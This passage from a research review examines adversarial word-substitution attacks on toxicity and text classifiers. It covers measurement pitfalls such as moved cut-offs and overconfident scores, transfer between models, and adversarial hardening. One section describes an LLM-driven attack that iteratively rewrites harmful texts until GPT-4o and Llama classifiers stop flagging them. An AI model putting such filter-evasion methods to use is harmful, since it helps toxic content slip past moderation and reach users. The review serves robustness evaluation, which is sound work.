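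| Furniturewala and Zubiaga | BERT | Comments | Yes | About 59%* | Not reported |

The results vary mostly with whether attackers can practise on the target filter. Attackers with this access can reduce recall to a few per cent, but the filter usually still catches between a quarter and two thirds of what other attackers send.

### Moved cut-offs

A filter that flags everything has 100% recall under any attack. Similarly, if hardening makes a classifier more likely to label any text toxic, the classifier will catch more altered toxic comments and can seem more robust, even if it is no better at telling toxic text from harmless text.

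Zhu and colleagues' results show signs of this. After training on altered toxic comments, their DistilBERT classifier missed 14.6% of such comments, down from 75.0%. But it also flagged 75.1% of harmless comments that attacks had altered to look toxic, up from 56.4%. On ordinary comments, a combined score for precision and recall fell by only about one point, so a test without altered harmless comments would hardly have shown the increase in wrongly flagged comments.

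Hardening still improved the classifier when Zhu and colleagues balanced the training data with altered harmless comments. The miss rate was 16.3% and the false-alarm rate 53.0%, both lower than before hardening. The same balanced training cut Detoxify's miss rate from 54.3% to 22.9%, while its false-alarm rate on altered harmless comments rose only from 1.6% to 4.0%.

A classifier that shifts towards labelling texts harmless can also look robust if most of the altered texts in the test are harmless. Furniturewala and Zubiaga proposed defending BERT without retraining by switching off the attention heads that contributed most to its errors on altered texts. (An attention head is a component that lets each position in a text draw on the others.) Switching off two of the model's 144 heads raised accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments from 0% to 66.0%, while accuracy on unaltered ones fell only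 from 94.88% to 94.71%.

They also repeated the test with different shares of toxic comments, which lets us separate the defence's effects on the two classes. The defence raised accuracy on altered texts by 66.5 points when 10% of the comments were toxic, but by only 7.3 points when 90% were. The gains lie almost on a straight line that reaches about zero at 100% toxic. So the defence corrected nearly three quarters of the harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, but practically none of the toxic comments that the attack had made look harmless.

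On unaltered comments, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.9 points when 10% were toxic and by 18.6 points when 90% were, which implies a loss of about 21 points of recall. It would therefore reduce BERT's clean recall from about 59% to about 38%, with no benefit against evaders. This is consistent with Furniturewala and Zubiaga's conclusion that the heads they switched off selectively detect toxic comments. However, they present the defence as matching or outperforming adversarial training on this dataset, and it does when measured by accuracy.

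Lowering the cut-off after an attack would catch many of TextFooler's finished texts, which often score just below the original cut-off. But an attacker who knew the new cut-off would keep editing the text until it scored below that too. A fair test therefore sets the cut-off before running the attack.

### Misses that aren't misses

Some of the misses that studies count are comments that are no longer toxic after the attack alters them. Rusert and colleagues warn that ordinary synonyms work badly as substitutes in offensive language because the synonyms tend to be less offensive. In one of ToxicTrap's tweets, "lousy" replaced a swear word describing a band's "arena tour". If the swear word was what made the tweet offensive, the classifier was right to change its answer.

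People who checked a sample of Zhu and colleagues' raw texts judged 88.5% of them toxic. Some of the other 11.5% may reflect disagreement about what counts as toxic, since Zhu and colleagues give no matching figure for the originals.

In the invented case, that share would make about 41 of the 360 successful alterations harmless. If the commenters post them anyway, the filter catches 90 of the remaining 459 toxic comments, so recall is 19.6% instead of 18%. If the commenters notice and post the original versions of those 41, the filter catches 131 of 500, or 26.2%. Invalid texts at this rate don't change the overall conclusion, but they would at the rates people found for some other attacks.

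Automatic filtering can instead make recall look too high. To remove harmless texts, Zhu and colleagues kept only those that two other models still classified as toxic. This removed about 137,000 texts, and human ratings from before and after the filtering imply that roughly three quarters of those were toxic. At least one of the two models had missed these toxic texts, so they may well have been the hardest to detect. Removing them probably overstates the filters' recall on the remaining set.

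Rusert and colleagues asked people whether 50 altered tweets kept their original meaning. The judges thought that 62% kept all of it and another 34% kept part of it, but they were not asked whether the tweets were still offensive.

### Overconfident scores

A classifier can also seem robust because the attack can't get useful information from its confidence scores. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, made a classifier badly overconfident by dividing its raw scores by a small number, called the temperature, before the softmax.

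With raw scores of 2 and 1, the softmax gives the first class 73% confidence. If deleting a word narrows the gap from 1 to 0.8, confidence falls to 69%, and an attacker can tell that the word matters. At a temperature of 0.1, confidence starts at 99.995% and falls only to 99.97%. With two classes, exact confidence values would still rank the words in the same order. But computers store a limited number of digits, and at a low enough temperature all the values round to 100%.

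Raina and colleagues tested this on short film reviews with DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Its clean accuracy was 89.0% at either temperature, because dividing both scores by the same number doesn't change which is larger. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4% when the model was overconfident. After they recalibrated the scores and reran the attack, accuracy fell back to 17.8%, because the search now found texts that had fooled the model all along.

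These accuracies correspond to attack success rates of 80% and 39%. In the invented case, an evaluator who measured a 39% success rate on an overconfident filter would report an attacked recall of 55% instead of 18%.

This can happen by accident. One published method of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it, raised accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%, but recalibration brought it down to 18.4%. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that rescales the updates during training. They recommend adjusting the temperature in every robustness test. Their own method, training at a high temperature, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% after recalibration, a much smaller gain, but seemingly a real one.

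An attacker who sees only rounded scores may be unable to recalibrate them, so overconfidence could hinder some real attacks. But Raina and colleagues found that a transfer attack from another model also lowered the overconfident model's accuracy, though by less than an attack using recalibrated scores.

### Detectors of altered text

Some defences add a second classifier to detect attacks. Its positive class is "altered" rather than "toxic", so its recall is the share of altered texts it detects. Xie and colleagues trained such detectors on texts from 11 attacks. When half the texts were altered, the detectors' accuracy was 84% to 97% if the targeted model was known and 83% to 91% if it wasn't.

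In real traffic, far fewer than half of the comments would be altered. Suppose a detector recognizes 90% of altered comments and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and the filter in the invented case blocks whatever either program flags. At *q* = 10%, recall on toxic comments rises from 82.8% to about 91%. But the filter blocks about 1,035 harmless comments instead of 95, and precision falls from 81% to about 31%. A detector with 90% accuracy on a balanced test could therefore make the system worse for most users. Sending flagged comments to a moderator would avoid most of the wrong blocks, but the moderator would have about a thousand more comments to read.

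### What a sound report should contain

To judge a toxicity filter's recall under attack, a reader needs these figures:

- The numbers of toxic and harmless texts in the test, and how many of each the filter gets right before the attack. Recall, precision and accuracy all follow from these.
- Recall on toxic texts after the attack, or the attack success rate on toxic texts that the filter had caught. The attack should run against the complete system, with its final cut-off and any detector in place.
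- The false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless texts at that same cut-off, before and after any hardening.
- The share of successful altered texts that people still call toxic, and the share of the originals that the same people call toxic.
- Results with recalibrated scores as well as the original ones.
- The number of queries per text, and whether the attacker sees scores, labels or nothing.
- Recall in use at several values of *q*, such as 1%, 10% and 100%, and the value at which the attack would cause more misses than the filter's ordinary errors.

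## Whether the attacks predict other failures

If word-substitution attacks expose a general weakness in text classifiers, texts that fool one model should often fool others, and training a model to resist the attacks should also reduce its other errors.

### Texts made for one model and tried on another

Jin and colleagues took texts that TextFooler had used to fool one model and tested them on two others trained for the same task. For long film reviews, the three models were BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (an older type that looks at a few neighbouring words at a time). For SNLI's sentence pairs, they were BERT and two older networks, InferSent and ESIM.

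| Test set | Texts made to fool | Tested on | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Accuracy on the transferred texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | BERT | Convolutional network | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | BERT | LSTM | 89.8% | 85.1% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | LSTM | BERT | 90.9% | 87.9% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | BERT | InferSent | 84.3% | 58.2% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | BERT | ESIM | 86.5% | 54.6% |
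| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | ESIM | BERT | 89.4% | 59.3% |

The altered reviews, all of which BERT misclassified, lowered the other two models' accuracy by only about five points. An altered review often only just crosses BERT's decision boundary, and there is no particular reason for it to cross another model's. The other model can also use the roughly 200 words that the attack left unchanged.

On SNLI, the same procedure lowered the other models' accuracy by 26 and 32 points. The SNLI sentences that TextFooler alters average eight words, so one or two replacements can remove most of the evidence for the right answer. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) reports a similar pattern for a different word-substitution attack. When the better of its two search methods was used to fool an LSTM, BERT correctly classified 77.5% of the altered texts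 for long film reviews, 64.3% for single-sentence reviews and 58.9% for SNLI. Both review collections involve the same task, so length probably explains much of the gap between them.

Some of the transfer on SNLI may occur because the altered text changes the right answer, not because the model makes an error. When a swap such as "girl" for "kid" changes the right answer, a good model should change its answer too, but the test counts this as a successful transfer. In Jin and colleagues' check, people's labels for the altered and original SNLI examples matched only 85% of the time, so a model that always agreed with these people would lose about 15 points, roughly half of what InferSent and ESIM lost. Li and colleagues also found that BERT-Attack's texts transfer better on sentence pairs than in text classification, possibly for the same reason.

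In Jin and colleagues' tests, texts made to fool the LSTM reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 74.9%, compared with 84.1% for texts made to fool BERT. On SNLI, texts made for ESIM reduced InferSent's accuracy more than texts made for BERT did. These results don't support their claim that texts made for BERT, the most accurate of their models, transfer best to other models. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020), which compared many more models, found that texts made for BERT transfer slightly worse than others, and that BERT resists texts made for other types of model better than those models resist one another's. It also found that BERT-type models spread their attention over more of the words in a text, which makes it harder to change their answers by altering a few.

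### Large language models as classifiers

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two language models from 2024, in *From Insight to Exploit*. Both models classified texts by following a written instruction, without training on labelled examples. The researchers used only harmful texts: spam, hateful or offensive tweets, severely toxic comments and false political statements.

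The main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, needs only the classifier's label. A language model generates an explanation of why the classifier flagged the text, turns the explanation into rewriting instructions, follows them and scores the result for similarity to the original. If the classifier still flags the text or the similarity is too low, the process repeats with that feedback, for up to eight rounds. The attack generated new texts for each target and succeeded on 47% to 97% of the texts against GPT-4o and 61% to 100% against Llama, depending on the collection.

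Sultana and colleagues also ran PromptAttack, an older program in which a language model follows fixed instructions such as adding typos, replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing. It never succeeded on more than 1.2% of the texts, which suggests that simple word swaps rarely fool these models. But the study didn't include TextFooler, which uses the target's confidence scores to choose its swaps, and a search with access to those scores might do considerably better.

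To test whether texts that fool one classifier also fool others, the researchers tried Dynamic Deceptor's successful texts on other models. A BERT model that had caught all the toxic comments before the attack missed 68.5% of those rewritten to fool GPT-4o and 90.9% of those rewritten to fool Llama. The researchers didn't test the texts that fooled GPT-4o on Llama, or the reverse. In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote the texts and Llama was the target, but the attacker checked each attempt against Llama, so these texts were also written for their target, not reused from another attack.

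The examples make the high transfer rates less impressive, because BERT may have been right about many of the comments it was counted as missing. In one example, the program was told to remove "any aggressive, profane, or derogatory language" from a comment. The rewritten comment still accuses someone of damaging Wikipedia's credibility, but without the swearing. In another, a false claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a loan guarantee became a claim that he "supported" it, which could be true. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their altered hateful and toxic texts seemed less aggressive, and they used a language model rather than people to judge similarity.

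Sultana and colleagues' test of a defence fits this explanation. They had a language model paraphrase each altered text before classification. For texts made to fool GPT-4o, this restored the original answer for 22% to 25% of the spam but only 1% to 2% of the toxic and hateful texts. Hauser and colleagues' random rewrites, by contrast, undid most of TextFooler's successes. Sultana and colleagues instead attribute the low rate for toxic and hateful texts to language models' tendency to tone down hateful text when they paraphrase it, which would also make the defence fail on texts that were still toxic.

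The researchers report that their attacks largely succeeded on the same texts, and suggest that some texts are inherently vulnerable. But two of the attacks fooled GPT-4o on 97% and 92% of hateful tweets, so both must have succeeded on at least 89% of those tweets, even if none was inherently more vulnerable than the others.

Some evidence suggests that attacks on small classifiers also work against a generative model. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard caught far fewer toxic comments after programs had altered them to fool smaller models. Some of those alterations were misspellings, so the drop can't be attributed to word swaps alone.

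### Retraining on attack texts

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training texts, added the altered texts that fooled BERT to the training set with their original labels, and retrained the model. Its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. TextFooler also had to change more words, but it still succeeded most of the time.

Morris and colleagues repeated this on the short reviews and found no significant gain. They added either 7,382 texts from TextFooler or 825 from the stricter TFAdjusted, and trained five models on each version of the training set, each with different random starting values. Resistance to attack varied considerably between models trained on the same texts. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each training set and seen an improvement by chance.

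It isn't surprising that adding finished attack texts to the training set helps so little, because TextFooler runs a new search against the retrained model. If it can choose from 50 candidates for each of three words, there are 125,000 possible combinations, and the training set contains at most one of them for each review.

Hauser and colleagues got much better results by varying the training texts instead. They found the 40% of words in each text that most influenced BERT and replaced them with random words whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original's, favouring the less similar ones. They chose new replacements on each pass through the data. The table compares this method with adding TextFooler's finished texts and with a more compute-intensive method that runs a faster attack throughout training.

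| Training | Passes through the data (AG's News / Yelp) | Accuracy on unaltered news | TextFooler's success rate on news | Accuracy on unaltered Yelp reviews | TextFooler's success rate on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 / 2 | 94.57% | 84.99% | 97.31% | 90.47% |
| With TextFooler's finished texts | 2 / 2 | 94.26% | 56.20% | 96.65% | 95.12% |
| With new attack texts throughout training | 12 / 5 | 92.83% | 34.54% | 95.94% | 59.52% |
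| With random word replacements | 12 / 12 | 94.82% | 52.37% | 97.10% | 29.79% |

Adding 179,335 finished attack texts to BERT's Yelp training data made TextFooler slightly more successful. Hauser and colleagues suspect that BERT learned little from these texts because the original model was so easy to fool that many of them needed only small changes. Of the Yelp texts, 26% differed from the original by one or two words, compared with 11% on AG's News. But training with random replacements also used six times as many passes through the data, so the type of text may not explain the whole difference. Training with new attack texts might also have worked better on Yelp if it had run longer, since Hauser and colleagues stopped it early to save computing time.

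The fall from 90.47% to 29.79% shows that BERT can learn to handle TextFooler's vocabulary. The random replacements came from the same word vectors that TextFooler uses, with the same minimum similarity. Before this training, many of the attack's words were rare in BERT's training data, and the median replacement on Yelp had occurred only 19 times in the training set. The added training exposed BERT to many more of these words, with the correct labels.

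The training also seemed to protect against restricted versions of two other attacks. On Yelp, PWWS's success rate fell from 33.26% to 10.52%, and BERT-Attack's from 49.53% to 16.49%. Hauser and colleagues had limited both attacks to replacements that met the same 0.5 minimum, so the attacks could use only words the training was designed to cover. They did not test the retrained model against the unrestricted versions, which had fooled the ordinary model far more often.

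A defence can also transfer between models because it recognises the attack's typical changes. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) presents a program that rewrites texts to undo an attack before they reach the classifier. The researchers trained it on attacks against BERT, then used it unchanged with RoBERTa, DistilBERT and another relative of BERT. Accuracy under TextFooler rose by an average of 16.6%, and RoBERTa gained more than BERT had. One of their explanations is that attacks on the same collection often make similar changes. If so, the program may have learned to recognise TextFooler's edits, which would help little against other kinds of change.

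In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) give better evidence that protection can carry over. They trained RoBERTa to resist attacks by slightly shifting the numbers that represent each word, in the direction that most increased the model's error, without using any altered texts. Across three tasks, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points under TextFooler and by 2 to 5 points under an attack that misspells words. The model had seen no misspellings from that attack in training, so it gained some protection against a different kind of change, but not much.

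### Hardening with "unrealistic" attacks

Realistic attacks are often slow to run. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether faster, unrealistic attacks could replace realistic ones in training. For text, they classed TextFooler and PWWS as realistic, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters (for example, changing "poorly" to "pKorly"), as unrealistic. They trained DistilBERT for one round on ordinary texts and four on texts altered by either DeepWordBug or TextFooler, then attacked it with TextFooler and PWWS.

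| Collection | Hardened with | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Nothing | 83.68% | 5.49% | 12.22% |
| Short film reviews | DeepWordBug | 83.40% | 9.34% | 19.57% |
| Short film reviews | TextFooler | 80.49% | 17.72% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | Nothing | 81.04% | 11.56% | 18.45% |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | 77.11% | 19.20% | 28.01% |
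| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 78.47% | 43.21% | 44.95% |
| News by topic (AG's News) | Nothing | 89.60% | 16.07% | 32.37% |
| News by topic (AG's News) | DeepWordBug | 89.80% | 17.29% | 39.87% |
| News by topic (AG's News) | TextFooler | 89.90% | 26.14% | 45.72% |

Training on DeepWordBug's texts helped every time, but less than training on TextFooler's. PWWS gives the fairer comparison because neither model had trained on it, and there DeepWordBug provided between 36% and 56% of TextFooler's improvement. Training for up to 20 rounds didn't close the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that DeepWordBug's texts were closer together in the model's last layer than TextFooler's. They think this is why more of the same texts didn't help.

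This is evidence about realistic attacks only if the attacks were labeled correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues took their criteria from Morris and colleagues, who list synonym attacks as "supposed to" preserve meaning and grammar and avoid suspicion. But Morris and colleagues also found that TextFooler often fails to do so. Dyrmishi and colleagues also ran a proofreading program, which eliminated 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful texts and only 7.31% of TextFooler's. That is good evidence about spelling, but a correctly spelled sentence can still be one that nobody would write. In 2023, a team led by Dyrmishi concluded from a survey of readers that word attacks are impractical where people read the text.

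People who evade filters do misspell words, although they rarely use DeepWordBug's particular spellings. For an operator who faces such people, it would be more useful to know whether training on TextFooler's texts protects against misspellings. The 2022 experiment doesn't show this, because it didn't test the hardened models against DeepWordBug.

### Ordinary errors after hardening

The most direct test of whether an attack predicts ordinary failures is to harden a model against it and count the model's errors on unaltered texts. If both kinds of error had the same cause, hardening should also reduce the ordinary errors. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment on Yelp, random word replacements cut TextFooler's success rate by two thirds, but BERT's error rate on unaltered reviews rose from 2.69% to 2.90%. In the 2022 experiment on offensive tweets, training on TextFooler's texts almost quadrupled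 accuracy under that attack, but the error rate on unaltered tweets rose from 19.0% to 21.5%. On news stories, the ordinary error rate fell slightly in both studies, by at most 0.3 percentage points.

These results suggest that TextFooler mostly exploits different weaknesses from those that cause errors on the standard test sets. But the test sets come from the same sources as the training texts, so a hardened model could still do better on typos, dialect or new topics. Hardening might also remove some ordinary errors while introducing others.

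Results from Raman and colleagues offer some support for the idea that errors under attack and errors on unfamiliar texts share a cause. In their main method, RoBERTa classifies a review by filling in the missing word in a sentence such as "This movie is ...". This resembles its pre-training, so it doesn't need a new layer with random starting weights. The method raised accuracy under TextFooler by 7 to 15 points without any attack texts in training, and improved results by 2% on five sentiment collections unlike the training data. The way developers fit a model to its task may therefore affect both kinds of error, though the benefit on unfamiliar texts was much smaller.

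When an altered text that fools one model also fools another, that is weaker evidence about ordinary failures. Two models trained on the same reviews can share an error because of a quirk in those reviews, and the text that fools both may be one that nobody would write. But if the text keeps its correct label, its success against both models shows that an evader could prepare it without access to the filter.

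A filter can be vulnerable even if texts that fool other models don't fool it. Film reviews altered to fool BERT seldom fooled the LSTM, but when TextFooler attacked the LSTM directly, it cut the LSTM's accuracy on the same set of reviews from 89.8% to 0.3%. An operator usually runs one model, and an evader who can query it only needs a text that fools that model.
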